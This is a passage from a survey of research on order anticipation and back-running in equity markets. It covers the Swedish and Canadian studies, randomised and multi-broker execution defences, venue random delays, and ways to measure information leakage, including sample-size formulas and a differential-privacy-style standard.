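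| Uncertainty about the value removed after round 1 | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Uncertainty removed after round 2 | 65% | 73% | 75% |

Back-running reduces the investor's profit by about a quarter, as its critics argue. Its defenders are also right that it reduces uninformed traders' losses and makes the final price more accurate, since it speeds up price discovery later in the day. But it slows price discovery early in the day, because the investor trades more cautiously and adds noise, which makes the price after the first round less accurate.

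The investor does slightly better against ten rivals than against one, because the ten compete with each other and the investor adds far more noise to its order. Better information can even hurt the rivals. If ten rivals reduce their error from half the size of the typical uninformed order to zero, their combined profit falls by a fifth and the investor's rises by about 0.5%. The investor adds more noise when its rivals are better informed, and it can profit from their mistakes because only it knows how much of its order was noise. With only one or two rivals, the investor does worse when they are better informed, which is the usual result.

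Yang and Zhu also estimated what such information might be worth to firms that fill private investors' orders. If the market shows net buying of 80,000 shares and a firm knows that private investors sold 20,000, it can infer that institutions bought 100,000. In the model, back-runners earn 5 to 30 basis points of private investors' trading volume, or billions of dollars a year across the US market, compared with 70 to 80 basis points for the institutions. These figures assume that private investors account for all uninformed trading. Nobody has measured whether firms use the information this way.

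### Fast traders that change sides

Nicholas Hirschey tested for anticipation using NASDAQ data that labelled fast traders. When fast traders bought aggressively, other investors tended to do the same over the next 30 seconds. The pattern was stronger when those investors had less reason to hide their orders. Xu and Cheng (2023), in *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading*, cite Hirschey's estimate that anticipation adds 14% to other investors' price impact. The data did not identify funds' orders, so Hirschey could not track how a fast trader traded while a fund's order was being filled.

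Van Kervel and Menkveld matched 5,136 orders from four funds with the trades of ten large high-frequency firms between January 2011 and March 2013. They could do this because Nasdaq's Swedish exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade at the end of the day.

When a fund started buying, the ten firms sold, building up an average short position of about $20,000 over the first seven hours of trading. If the fund was still buying after that, they began buying too, and after about 20 hours they had bought roughly $300,000 of the stock. When a fund was selling, they switched to the fund's side sooner. Only about a sixth of the funds' purchases and a tenth of their sales lasted long enough for the firms to hold a clear position in the fund's direction.

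To test whether the firms were following the price rather than the fund, Van Kervel and Menkveld compared each order with a period of similar volume, volatility and price changes when none of the four funds was trading the stock. The firms also traded against price moves in those periods, but mostly did not switch to trading with them. Their early selling therefore looks partly like ordinary market making, while their later buying seems to depend on the presence of a large order.

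That late switch fits back-running better than predation, in which the firms would buy early and sell to the fund. The price evidence also fits back-running better. On average, 5.7 of the 8.5 basis points by which an order moved the price remained a day later, which suggests that the funds had useful information. When the firms' trading alongside an order was one standard deviation heavier than usual, the lasting move was about 15 basis points. None of the four funds was a heavily indebted investor facing a forced sale, so the results provide little evidence about how fast traders would treat one.

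The same increase in trading alongside a fund was associated with $4,480 of extra cost for the fund, roughly doubling the average of $4,294. Van Kervel and Menkveld claim only an association. The firms' gross profit rose by only $850. Some of the difference may have gone to other traders, but some probably has nothing to do with anticipation. If a fund has good news about a company, the price is likely to rise while it buys, whether or not anyone trades alongside it.

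It is also unclear whether funds as a group lost. In an earlier draft, van Kervel and Menkveld found that an order's costs were 46% lower when fast firms traded heavily against it and 169% higher when they traded heavily in the same direction. These firms may accept losses on many brief orders to find the few long-running ones worth joining, which would transfer money from large orders to small ones.

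### A charge on messages in Canada

Korajczyk and Murphy could better test for cause and effect because Canada's market regulator began charging traders for messages as well as trades on April 1, 2012. High-frequency firms, which constantly place and cancel orders, reduced their messages and trades by about a fifth. Funds send few messages, so the charge barely affected them directly.

The regulator's records gave each trader a coded identity, which let Korajczyk and Murphy follow about 1.2 million institutional trades of at least C$100,000 between January 2012 and June 2013. They compared costs in the three months on either side of the change. The fixed part of the cost, which they interpret as the spread, rose by 3 basis points. The part that grows with order size fell by 14.5%. In basis points, the change in cost for an order worth *Q* Canadian dollars was

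$$\Delta = 3.0 - 0.98\,\ln\!\left(\frac{Q}{100{,}000}\right)$$

| Order size | Change in cost | In Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +3.0 basis points | +$30 |
| $720,000 (the average) | +1.1 basis points | +$77 |
| $2.1 million | None | None |
| $10 million | −1.5 basis points | −$1,500 |

The average order became more expensive after the change, while the largest became cheaper. Orders above $2.1 million made up only 7% of orders but 45% of volume, which helps explain why researchers have drawn different lessons from the same event. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that spreads rose by 9% and that institutions paid more for market orders.

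Something else might have changed in April 2012, so Korajczyk and Murphy divided institutions into thirds by how profitable their earlier trades had been after five days. Price impact fell by 27.5% for the most successful third and by about 10% for the middle third, and did not change significantly for the rest. A general improvement in the market should have helped all three groups. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that fast trading costs large, well-informed investors money, although the same experiment shows that fast trading benefits small orders.

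Most of that cost seems to come from ordinary inventory management rather than prediction. A market maker that has just sold to a fund is short of shares and wants to buy them back, so it competes with the fund even if it does not know that more orders are coming. The main fast market maker in a stock typically closed 21.6% of a modest position within 15 minutes when no large order was under way, and 32.4% during a large order. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference, which is a third of the higher figure, to back-running and the rest to inventory management. The split is rough, because a market maker might also hurry during a large order for fear of being caught with a larger position. But if it is about right, a perfectly enforced ban on back-running would leave most of the competition in place.

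### Markets where funds did not pay more

*High-Frequency Trading and Institutional Trading Costs* (2018) rejects the hypothesis that fast traders back-ran institutions in Canadian government bond futures. The fast traders mostly supplied small amounts of liquidity. After several more fast traders entered the market in November 2011, institutions' implementation shortfall, spreads and short-term price impact all fell. Investors rarely have the kind of private information about a government bond that they might have about a company, so a back-runner has less to discover in this market.

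*High-Frequency Trading and the Execution Costs of Institutional Investors* (Brogaard, Hendershott and colleagues, 2014) studied trading in London shares around upgrades that made the exchange's systems faster. High-frequency trading increased after each upgrade, but institutions' average execution costs did not change. Costs could still have fallen for small orders and risen for large ones, as they did in Canada.

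Simple trends over time are less useful as evidence. Van Kervel and Menkveld's earlier draft reports that high-frequency firms' share of US trading grew from about 21% to 56% between 2005 and 2010, while institutions' average shortfall rose from 15 to 20 basis points. The financial crisis in the middle of this period would have raised costs anyway.

In theory, an anticipator can also help the large trader. *Are Large Traders Harmed by Front-running HFTs?* (Xu and Cheng, 2023) models an informed investor who sends one order, which takes time to reach the market. A fast rival predicts the order, buys first, and sells its whole position when the order arrives. If the investor wants 100,000 shares and the rival has bought 37,000, the dealer then sees net buying of only 63,000 and raises the price less.

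The rival's early purchases have already pushed the price up, so the investor gains only if those purchases were well hidden among uninformed orders. Suppose the rival predicts perfectly. If uninformed trading is as heavy during the rival's purchases as when the investor's order arrives, the formulas give the investor 37% more profit than it would make without the rival. If it is only a fifth as heavy, the investor makes about 22% less. If it is about 39% as heavy, the rival leaves the investor's profit unchanged.

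This rival has to sell immediately, so it cannot keep the shares, which is its most harmful option. In *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading*, Xu and Cheng let the rival keep them. A rival that does not mind holding shares goes on buying when the investor's order arrives, and always leaves the investor worse off. One that dislikes holding them sells some back and may help the investor. Xu and Cheng suggest that this difference explains why studies disagree. Hirschey, and separately Korajczyk and Murphy, observed fast traders buying alongside large buyers, while traders around the United States Oil Fund's monthly roll mostly took the other side of the fund's trades.

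Prices adjust sooner with either kind of rival, but in this model they do not end up more accurate, because the rival knows nothing the investor doesn't. Yang and Zhu's final price is more accurate because their investor trades twice and must compete in the second round. Xu and Cheng's investor trades only once, so their results may not carry over to a fund that spreads an order over many hours.

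### Whether research still pays

The four Swedish funds' information was about half reflected in prices after three hours. Back-running can therefore bring a price change forward by hours, or perhaps a day or two for the longest orders. That matters to someone selling that afternoon, but companies rarely base major investments on one afternoon's share price. If investors gave up research, prices could be wrong for months, which would do much more harm.

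The evidence is mixed on whether fast and algorithmic trading has made prices less accurate. Yang and Zhu cite work by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan in which fast traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and sell before lasting falls, which helps prices adjust. They also cite Brian Weller's finding that where algorithmic trading was heavier, more of the price change came only when a company announced its earnings. This may be because investors did less research before the announcement, as critics fear, or because they hid their trades better.

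In *Trading on Long-term Information*, Garriott and Riordan found that informed investors' volumes and profits stayed roughly constant over 11 years of share trading in Toronto. These investors traded patiently over weeks, and short-term traders usually took the other side of their orders rather than trading in the same direction. This is direct evidence against the claim that anticipators have driven informed investors away, but it cannot measure how much more research investors would have done without anticipators, or how many funds never started.

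A later version complicates the Swedish results too. In *The price impacts of informed investors*, Garriott and Riordan (2026) identified accounts that had profited from earnings surprises and found that their trades had negative, temporary price impacts, meaning the price tended to dip for a while when they bought. Another group of accounts had lasting price impacts but traded the wrong way before earnings surprises, and seemed to be acting on public information.

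Van Kervel and Menkveld treated a lasting price change as a sign of private information. If the Swedish orders resembled those of this other group, the fast firms may have been trading alongside investors reacting to public news, and taking less of the reward for original research than it appeared. Korajczyk and Murphy identified informed investors by their past profits, so their results depend less on this assumption.

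### Why there are few newer samples

Publication dates make this evidence look more recent than it is. Korajczyk and Murphy's paper came out in 2019, but its data end in June 2013. Sweden's records became much less useful in March 2014, when Nasdaq's exchange let firms choose whether to have their names published and many high-frequency traders opted out.

The newer studies of Australian dark pools and of Hyperliquid cover parts of the question, but neither repeats the Canadian test of how the cost of large hidden orders changes when fast trading becomes more expensive.

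The older results still help show which orders are at risk. Long, informed orders gave fast traders time to detect them and a reason to join, and newer technology does not remove that reason. The seven-hour delay in Sweden and the $2.1 million threshold in Canada are less likely to still hold, because both depend on how well the programs of the time could detect and hide orders. Regulators that record the account behind each order could measure the delay and the threshold again.

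## Randomised orders as a defence, 2001–2026

An investor whose orders reveal its plans can make those orders harder to interpret by adding random trades or by randomising order sizes or times. In Yang and Zhu's model, the investor does this when rivals can observe its first order closely. The model builds on earlier work about company insiders, who must disclose their trades by law.

### An insider who must disclose every trade

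*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) extended Kyle's model to an insider who must publish each order after placing it. The insider knows what a stock is worth and trades in *N* rounds. After each disclosure, dealers correct the price before the next round.

As in Yang and Zhu's model, a first order without noise would reveal the stock's value. But dealers who relied on this would treat all later orders as uninformed and stop moving the price in response. The insider could sell a few shares first, wait for dealers to lower the price, and then buy as many as it liked.

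In equilibrium, the insider therefore randomises and the dealers allow for it. Yan, Yang and colleagues, in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, include this result as a special case of a more general model. The order in round *n* is

$$x_n = \beta_n(v - p_{n-1}) + z_n, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(z_n) = \frac{N-n}{N-n+1}\,\sigma_u^2$$

Here *v*, *β* and the random part *z* mean the same as in Yang and Zhu's model, *p* is the price after the previous disclosure, and *σ_u* is the typical size of the net uninformed order in each round. With ten rounds, noise makes up 90% of the variance of the first order and 50% of the variance of the ninth. The last order contains no noise, because the insider has no later trades to protect.

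Suppose there are two rounds, the insider's typical advantage is $1 a share and the typical uninformed order is 100,000 shares. An insider that finds the stock underpriced by $1 starts from a purchase of about 71,000 shares, then adds or subtracts a random amount that is typically just as large. A quarter of all first orders go in the wrong direction. The formulas give these average profits:

| Situation | Insider's profit over two rounds |
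|---|---|
| No disclosure | $88,000 |
| Disclosure, with noise | $71,000 |
| Disclosure, if the insider could only trade without noise | $50,000 |

The noise costs the insider about $18,000 in the first round. The insider recovers the same amount in the second, because the misleading disclosure has left the price further from the stock's value. The net benefit arises because the dealers know that the insider randomises, so they change the price half as much in response to a given order.

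Yan and colleagues show that the insider would earn exactly the same if it announced its trading rule in advance, including the amount of noise, as long as it kept the random draws secret. They also find that the insider adds no noise in the first round if it expects to learn at least as much new information before the second round as it had in the first, because it will soon have a fresh advantage.

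### Hiding an order from a rival that watches prices

A fund with 300,000 shares to sell has less freedom than this insider, because it must reverse any trade it makes in the wrong direction. Moallemi, Park and Van Roy (2008), in *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur*, model a trader who has to sell a whole position within *T* periods. The arbitrageur, a rival hoping to profit from the sale, doesn't know the size of the position and sees only price changes:

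$$\Delta p_t = \lambda(u_t + v_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

The trader buys *u* shares and the arbitrageur buys *v*, with sales counted as negative. *λ* is permanent price impact, and *ε* is a random price move. The arbitrageur starts with a rough estimate of the trader's position. In each period, it subtracts the effect of its own trade from the price change and uses Bayes' rule to decide how much of the rest to attribute to the trader.

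How quickly it learns depends on *ρ*, its initial uncertainty about the position divided by the typical amount of random trading in one period. If the trader sells in equal slices, the updating rule implies that the uncertainty about the original position after *n* slices is

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{1 + n\rho^2/T^2}}$$

In an example with 20 slices, the arbitrageur's initial uncertainty is 100,000 shares. If random trading is typically 10,000 shares a period, that uncertainty halves after 12 slices. If random trading is only 1,000 shares, a single slice reduces the uncertainty to about 20,000. If random trading is 100,000 shares, the arbitrageur learns almost nothing even from all 20 slices.

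When *ρ* is low, the trader can ignore the arbitrageur and sell in equal slices. When *ρ* is high, it sells almost everything in the last two periods, leaving the arbitrageur no time to use what it learns. Between these extremes, the trader works out from public prices what the arbitrageur believes, then sells faster if the arbitrageur's estimate is becoming accurate and more slowly if random price moves have misled it. The schedule therefore depends on price moves, but unlike the insider, this trader adds no noise of its own.

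Moallemi and colleagues compare each strategy with the cost of selling everything at once. With no arbitrageur, selling in equal slices over 20 periods costs 52.5% as much. Waiting and selling half in each of the last two periods costs 75% as much, with or without an arbitrageur. When *ρ* is high, a trader that ignores the arbitrageur and sells in equal slices pays more than an immediate sale would have cost, and up to twice as much as a trader following the best strategy.

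Most of that saving comes from waiting, because selling only in the last two periods does about as well as the best strategy when *ρ* is high. Moallemi and colleagues also tested a trader that sells at a constant rate but chooses the best time to start. Compared with this trader, the best strategy saves close to 20% at intermediate values of *ρ* and less elsewhere.

The model probably makes waiting look too attractive. Its price impact is permanent, so trading quickly costs nothing extra, and the arbitrageur has to close its position one period after the trader's deadline. The arbitrageur also knows when the sale starts and ends. If a real fund always waited until the last minutes of the day, rivals would soon wait to trade then too.

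### Fixed and random slices compared

A simpler defence for execution algorithms is to vary the size and time of each slice at random. The fund in the earlier example buys 300,000 shares in 30 slices, now spaced ten minutes apart. A randomised version would pick a random size between 5,000 and 15,000 shares for each slice and a random moment within each ten-minute window.

This example assumes that the order makes up 5% of market trades. By the detection rule described earlier, a rival that can filter trades by size and time needs to see eight of the fund's trades to detect the order, while one that knows only their direction needs to see 80. Once it detects the order, the rival buys 30,000 shares and holds them until the fund finishes, as in the first worked example.

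| | Fixed slices | Random slices |
|---|---|---|
| Next slice | 10,000 shares at a known time | 5,000 to 15,000 shares at any moment in the window |
| Fund's purchases in the next hour | 60,000 shares | Typically 53,000 to 67,000 shares |
| Fund's extra cost if each slice is one trade | $3,300 | None; the order ends before the rival detects it |
| Fund's extra cost if each slice is ten trades | $4,350 | $3,300 |

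Randomising prevents detection completely when the order consists of 30 trades, but saves only about a quarter of the extra cost when it consists of 300. The 300-trade case in the last row is more realistic, because slices of 10,000 shares are usually too large to fill in one trade. In that case, the rival sees enough one-sided buying to detect the order from direction alone while the fund still has 220,000 shares to buy. The rival's profit depends on that remaining quantity rather than the exact timing of each slice.

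The rival can also learn how the program randomises. If the rival knows that one slice arrives in every ten-minute window, and nine minutes of a window have passed without one, it knows that the fund will buy within the next minute. The fund could avoid this by making the gaps between slices memoryless, so that the time since the last slice doesn't help predict the next one. But with gaps averaging ten minutes, the number of slices in five hours would typically vary between about 25 and 35. The fund might reach its deadline with 50,000 shares still to buy, and a rush to catch up would be easy to notice.

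Uneven slices also cost more when fast trading causes temporary price impact. If a 10,000-share slice raises the price by half a cent and the effect then fades, 30 equal slices cost the fund $1,500. Random sizes between 5,000 and 15,000 shares raise this to about $1,625, and random sizes between zero and 20,000 raise it to about $2,000.

Delaying the whole order by a random amount adds much more risk. With daily volatility of 1.5%, a $50 stock typically moves about 29 cents in an hour, which changes the cost of 300,000 shares by $88,000 in either direction. The rival in the first worked example cost the fund $4,050. For an uninformed fund with many orders, these gains and losses should roughly cancel out. A fund buying on good news will lose money on average by waiting, since the price is likely to rise.

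### Using several brokers

Random slices do not hide the parent order from the broker that handles it. In the model in *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets* (Aqsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2024), a broker can learn more from its client's orders than other traders can from prices alone. A broker might also tell other clients about the order. Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2019) found that when funds had to sell large portfolios, clients of the brokers handling the sales were more likely to prey on the funds than to buy from them. Predation raised the funds' selling costs by 40%.

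A fund can limit what any one broker knows by splitting an order among several. *Preventing Information Leakage*, a study accepted by the journal *Management Science*, finds that investors do this more when they are better informed. Better-informed trades would normally move prices more, but the split trades moved prices less than similar trades through one broker, and fewer of the brokers' other clients followed them.

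The figures are in Brogaard, Li and colleagues' *Internet Appendix for Preventing Information Leakage*. When investors bought through more than one broker, the stock's return over the next five days was 13.5 basis points higher than after purchases through a single broker. There was no significant difference for sales. The main comparison found these differences in cost:

| Measure | Several brokers compared with one |
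|---|---|
| Price impact after 5 minutes | 3.9 basis points lower |
| Price impact after 15 minutes | 10.1 basis points lower |
| Price impact after 30 minutes | 15.9 basis points lower |
| Implementation shortfall | 7.5 basis points lower |

Another comparison implies that other clients of the same broker traded about 44% less in the stock the next day and 51% less the day after. Using three brokers instead of two brought little further benefit.

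The size of the saving is uncertain. In another comparison, of different investors trading the same stock on the same day, price impact was only 1 to 2 basis points lower for those using several brokers. Investors also choose when to use several brokers, so some of the difference may reflect the orders or market conditions they chose. But both comparisons found lower impact with several brokers, even though better-informed orders should have had more impact.

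Public data can undo some of this protection if they identify the broker. Markets Media's *2016 Canadian Market Structure Forecast* (2016) notes that the broker numbers on Canadian trades could help others identify large orders. Brokers could avoid this by trading under an anonymous number, but funds then gave them less credit for their activity when choosing whom to hire. In the multi-broker study, trading entirely anonymously was associated with 5 to 8 basis points less price impact, beyond the benefit of using several brokers.

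In *Splitting and Shuffling*, Han and Kim found that institutions split informed large orders among more brokers and over more days than uninformed ones. The institutions also tended to keep the same broker for an uninformed order but switch brokers during an informed one. A broker that knows a client's habits might therefore suspect that an unusually small order is part of a larger, informed one.

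If a fund assigns both informed and uninformed orders to brokers at random, a broker can't infer anything from having been chosen. Some funds use an "algo wheel", a program that distributes orders among brokers' algorithms, often at random. In Global Trading's *Fighting information leakage with innovation*, Eric Heleine, then head of trading at Groupama Asset Management, described wheels as a way to disguise the fund's intentions. However, if the wheel sends each parent order to one broker, that broker still sees the whole order.

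A fund can also avoid splitting an order by trading the whole order with one firm. XTX Markets, which sells this service, told Global Trading that for selected trades it could take on a whole parent order with no market impact. The firm may still have to trade in the market to get rid of the position.

Some informed investors may accept leaks because they expect to benefit from other people's. *The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports that investors who had made informed trades were more likely to follow others' informed trades later. It suggests that brokers may run a kind of club in which clients take turns sharing information. A fund that spread its orders thinly among many brokers might lose access to tips, because the less lucrative clients in the study did not seem to receive them.

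### Random delays and matching times

Trading venues can randomise the timing of everyone's orders. ParFX, a currency-trading platform that opened in 2013, holds each order for a random time of 20 to 80 milliseconds, so a trader who is a few microseconds faster gains almost nothing.

Suppose a venue delays each message by 1 to 3 milliseconds, chosen independently, and one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another. Without the delay, the faster trader would win every race. With it, the chance that the slower one wins is

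$$\frac{(1 - d/D)^{k+1}}{k+1}$$

Here *d* is the speed difference, *D* is the 2-millisecond range of delays, and *k* is the number of copies of the order that the faster trader sends. With one copy, the slower trader wins 45% of the time. With five copies, it wins only 12% of the time, because the faster trader needs just one copy to draw a short delay and doesn't have to predict which one will. A venue can stop this tactic by charging for extra messages or giving all of a firm's messages the same delay.

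A venue can also randomise when it matches orders. The London Stock Exchange ends its closing auction at a random time within a 30-second period. This makes it risky to place a large false order and cancel it at the last instant. If every moment in the period is equally likely, a false order left in place for the first ten seconds has a one-in-three chance of being there when the auction ends.

Like frequent batch auctions, these measures do little to hide a large parent order. The random closing time hides when the match will happen, but exchanges usually publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders during the auction.

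## Measuring how much information an order leaks, 2010s onward

Funds that randomise their slices or use several brokers rarely know how much leakage they have prevented. If a fund buys a stock all day and the price rises 20 basis points, some of the rise may be the fund's own impact, some may come from investors who read the same news and would have bought anyway, and the rest may come from traders who detected the order and bought because of it. Only the last part is due to leakage, but the fund cannot separate it from the others by looking at the price.

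The broker ITG ran into this problem in its cost reports, according to Polidore, Li and Chen in *Put A Lid On It*. ITG's model estimated how much other people trading in the same direction had added to a client's costs, but it could not separate trades prompted by the client's order from coincidental ones. In an ITG survey of 82 traders at investment firms, 35% thought leakage accounted for most of their trading costs, but they had the same difficulty separating the causes.

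### Why prices after each trade can mislead

Most brokers rank dark pools much as the pools score their clients, by looking at the price shortly after each trade. If the price falls after a fund buys, the seller may have had information the fund lacked, a problem called adverse selection. If the price rises, the purchase looks good.

Polidore and colleagues point out that a pool that leaks information can get a good score. Suppose a fund wants 51,000 shares and buys the first 1,000 in a dark pool. Someone there detects the order and pushes the price up 3 cents. The fund appears to have gained $30 on those shares, but it pays $1,500 more for the other 50,000. An order can also leak information without trading, which leaves no trade to score.

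In *Single Dealer Platforms in Execution Algos*, Mittal describes a similar problem with platforms where one market maker takes the other side of every order. If a broker sends such a platform a series of 100-share buy orders, the market maker knows which broker sent them and can infer that a client is buying a large amount. Each trade may look fair on its own while the parent order becomes more expensive. These platforms charge brokers no commission, so brokers have little incentive to look for the harm. Mittal's company, BestEx Research, sells execution algorithms.

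Cacciatore found in 2025 that few institutional investors could isolate a venue's effect. Most relied on their brokers' scores, which mix the quality of a pool with the broker's decisions about when to use it. If a broker tries a pool only after failing to find shares elsewhere, its trades there tend to come just before the price rises.

### Switching off one dark pool at random

ITG ran an experiment. For 70% of parent orders, its router disabled one randomly chosen dark pool for the first 30 seconds. The other 30% could use every pool. ITG then estimated how often the price moved away from the order by more than half the bid–ask spread within ten seconds.

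Investors who happen to want the same stock should be equally common in both groups, so a difference between the groups suggests that the disabled pool leaks information. The price moved away significantly less often when ITG disabled any one of three pools, which it labelled R, S and T. All three had unremarkable adverse-selection scores, so the usual ranking by those scores would not have identified them.

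ITG used more than 20 pools. Even if none of them leaked, 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce about one significant difference by chance, so one of the three results may be a false positive. The published results cover only the first ten seconds and do not show how much the leaks added to the cost of whole orders. ITG did not name the pools, and it had a commercial interest in the results. Markets Media's *ITG Launches Enhanced Dark Aggregation Algorithm* reports that the company promoted its Dark algorithm as using such experiments to decide where to send orders.

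### How many orders a cost experiment needs

Mittal recommends testing the cost of whole orders directly. A broker would randomly assign parent orders to two algorithms that differ only in whether they use a certain venue, then compare the average implementation shortfall. The number of orders needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_1+z_2)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the difference the test should detect, and *σ* is the typical variation in shortfall from one order to the next. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z₂* to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

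The variation is large because prices move for many reasons while a fund trades. For an order spread evenly over a day, *σ* is roughly the stock's daily volatility divided by √3, or 87 basis points at a volatility of 1.5%. The last column of the table assumes a fund places 20 full-day orders every trading day, or about 5,000 a year.

| Difference to detect | Orders per group, 1% volatility | Orders per group, 1.5% volatility | Time needed at 1.5% volatility |
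|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | 52,000 | 118,000 | 47 years |
| 2 basis points | 13,000 | 29,000 | 12 years |
| 5 basis points | 2,100 | 4,700 | 2 years |
| 10 basis points | 520 | 1,200 | 6 months |

Mittal estimates that confirming a one-basis-point effect would take about 50,000 full-day orders. If that means 50,000 in each group, it implies a *σ* of 56 basis points, close to the figure for a stock with 1% volatility. If it means 50,000 in total, *σ* would have to be about 40 basis points. A fund might get *σ* that low by subtracting the whole market's movement from each order's cost.

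If the fund's orders average $2 million, one basis point costs it $1 million a year, but the fund can't detect a difference that small in any useful time. It would need more than six years to detect even the rival in the first worked example, who added 2.7 basis points to the fund's cost, and by then the algorithms and the rivals would have changed.

A single fund can still detect large leakage costs. Carter's *Information leakage* cites a 2023 BlackRock estimate that asking several dealers for quotes on an exchange-traded fund could cost as much as 0.73% through leakage. With a *σ* of 87 basis points, a fund could detect an effect that large with about 22 orders in each group. The investment firm Janus Henderson told Carter it tries new algorithms on small samples before running larger randomised comparisons. Small samples can rule out a very bad algorithm but can't reliably rank several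 good ones.

The hedge fund AHL ran a test of this kind for a year, randomly assigning trades in ten stock-index futures markets to human traders or a computer. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, found no significant difference in cost in at least five of the markets. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments* (2025), found effects in a few markets. Neither result isolates leakage, because people and computers trade differently in many ways.

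In the AHL data, one order can also affect the cost of later orders, which the formula does not account for. If a leaky order in the morning pushes up the price, an afternoon order for the same stock costs more even if it uses a safer method. Bojinov and Shephard therefore allow each result to depend on all earlier assignments, and the 2025 analysis separately estimates each assignment's effects on current and later costs.

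Brokers can run larger tests by combining orders from many clients. FinanceFeeds' *BestEx puts VWAP into question with launch of IS Zero* reports that BestEx Research had run randomised tests on more than $20 billion of trades. At the average order size in Beason and Wahal's data, that would be about 70,000 orders. BestEx published the result to promote its own algorithm, so an independent test would be more convincing.

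A shorter measurement period also reduces the number of orders needed. Over ten seconds, a stock with 1.5% daily volatility typically moves about 3 basis points, so 150 orders per group would be enough to detect a one-basis-point difference in the price move. But the fast traders in van Kervel and Menkveld's Swedish data took about seven hours to start buying alongside a fund, so a ten-second test would miss that buying.

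### Whether regular orders cost more

In *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, Sağlam (2020) compared more predictable orders with less predictable ones. The sample was more than 20,000 parent orders in S&P 500 stocks, placed by 146 investors from January 2011 to March 2012. The orders averaged about $1 million, or 1.8% of the volume traded while they ran. One broker handled them all with a VWAP strategy, so the results do not depend on differences between brokers or strategies.

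Sağlam used three signals of predictability:

- how little the sizes of the child trades varied
- how little the time between them varied
- how closely the quantity traded followed the time elapsed.

When a signal was one standard deviation stronger, the order cost 1.6 to 1.8 basis points more, or $160 to $180 on a $1 million order. That is a large difference, given that the median cost was 2.7 basis points.

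Regular orders might cost more for reasons other than anticipation. For example, an algorithm that has fallen behind schedule may trade at steady intervals and also pay more to catch up. Sağlam controlled for many features of each order, including how often the algorithm traded aggressively, then studied two changes that made anticipation harder. One was the SEC's ban on "unfiltered access", which had let trading firms send orders through a broker's connection without the broker's risk checks. The other was an increase in random trading, which makes patterns harder to see.

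Predictability added less to costs after each change, as one would expect if anticipation had caused part of the extra cost. This is better evidence than the correlation alone. However, both changes affected the whole market, and other conditions may have changed at the same time.

Predictable orders moved prices with a delay, which fits back-running by traders who learn about an order gradually. Sağlam found no sign that predictability made uninformed orders cheaper, although the theory of sunshine trading suggests it would. But the investors had not announced these orders, so potential counterparties could not be sure the orders were uninformed.

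Sağlam calculated the signals from the broker's records, which already grouped the child trades by parent order. An outsider would first have to find those trades, which is sometimes easy. On July 19, 2012, the prices of Coca-Cola, IBM, McDonald's and Apple rose and fell in alternating half-hours, probably because of a scheduled algorithm. One of the later lows in Coca-Cola came a few minutes early, perhaps because other traders had begun to anticipate it.

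### Whether an observer could make money

In *Do Algorithmic Executions Leak Information?*, Sofianos and Xiang applied a test they call BadMax to Goldman Sachs's algorithms and found no leakage that predatory traders could profitably exploit. They explain that the algorithms use small trades to fill orders in stocks that are about to move, which makes these orders expensive to identify and follow. A trader who often mistakes unrelated small trades for part of a large order can lose more on those mistakes than they gain when they are right.

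Failing to profit in such a test shows only that the detection method used was not good enough, and a rival with better data or lower costs might succeed. Goldman also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the algorithms that passed. But the result agrees with the experience of the hedge fund CFM, which has repeatedly failed to find much reaction to its own orders.

### A definition borrowed from data privacy

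A fund can also measure what an observer could infer, without estimating anyone's profit. In *Defining and Controlling Information Leakage in US Equities Trading*, Américo, Bishop and colleagues (2024) adapted a definition from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. Most of the researchers worked at Proof Trading, a broker that sells execution algorithms.

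The observer measures something about the market, such as net buying over ten minutes. Let *P₀(A)* be the probability of a result *A* when the fund is absent, and *P₁(A)* the probability when it is trading. The fund's trading meets the standard if, for every possible result,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}P_0(A) \le P_1(A) \le e^{\varepsilon}P_0(A)$$

A smaller *ε* means less leakage. If *e^ε* is 1.1, an imbalance that normally occurs 10% of the time may occur between 9.1% and 11% of the time when the fund is trading. A second parameter, *δ*, lets the fund break the rule for rare results whose total probability is small. (This *δ* has nothing to do with the one in the sample-size formula.)

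If the fund is equally likely to be present or absent, an observer who sees only this measurement can guess correctly with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

For *e^ε* = 1.1, this is 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. For *e^ε* = 2, it is 75%, but the true limit is 67%, because no result can be more than twice as likely with the fund as without it.

Standard differential privacy adds random noise to the published data. Américo and colleagues use other people's trades to hide the fund's trades instead of adding noise. They tested this on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using data from the first quarter of 2023. The observer measured the difference between purchases at the best offer and sales at the best bid over ten minutes.

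With *e^ε* = 2, the fund could add an average of about 0.11% of a day's volume to this difference in ten minutes. If all its trades took displayed offers, that would be about 4% of what normally trades in that time. Américo and colleagues put the share at just over 10%, but they calculated it on a scale where perfectly balanced trading is 100 instead of zero.

Even the 4% figure assumes that the fund, before choosing its own amount, knows what everyone else will trade in those ten minutes. Without that knowledge, it could trade almost nothing, because adding shares at a busy moment might produce an imbalance that almost never occurs naturally. When the researchers let the fund break the rule for the most extreme 15% of results at each end, it could add about 0.06% of a day's volume.

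The standard is much harder to meet for a whole order, because the values of *ε* from each period add up. A trading day has 39 ten-minute periods. To keep *e^ε* at 2 for the whole day, a fund that divides its allowance equally among them can change the probability of each result by less than 2% in any one period. It can do somewhat better by calculating after each period how much it actually revealed and using the unused allowance later.

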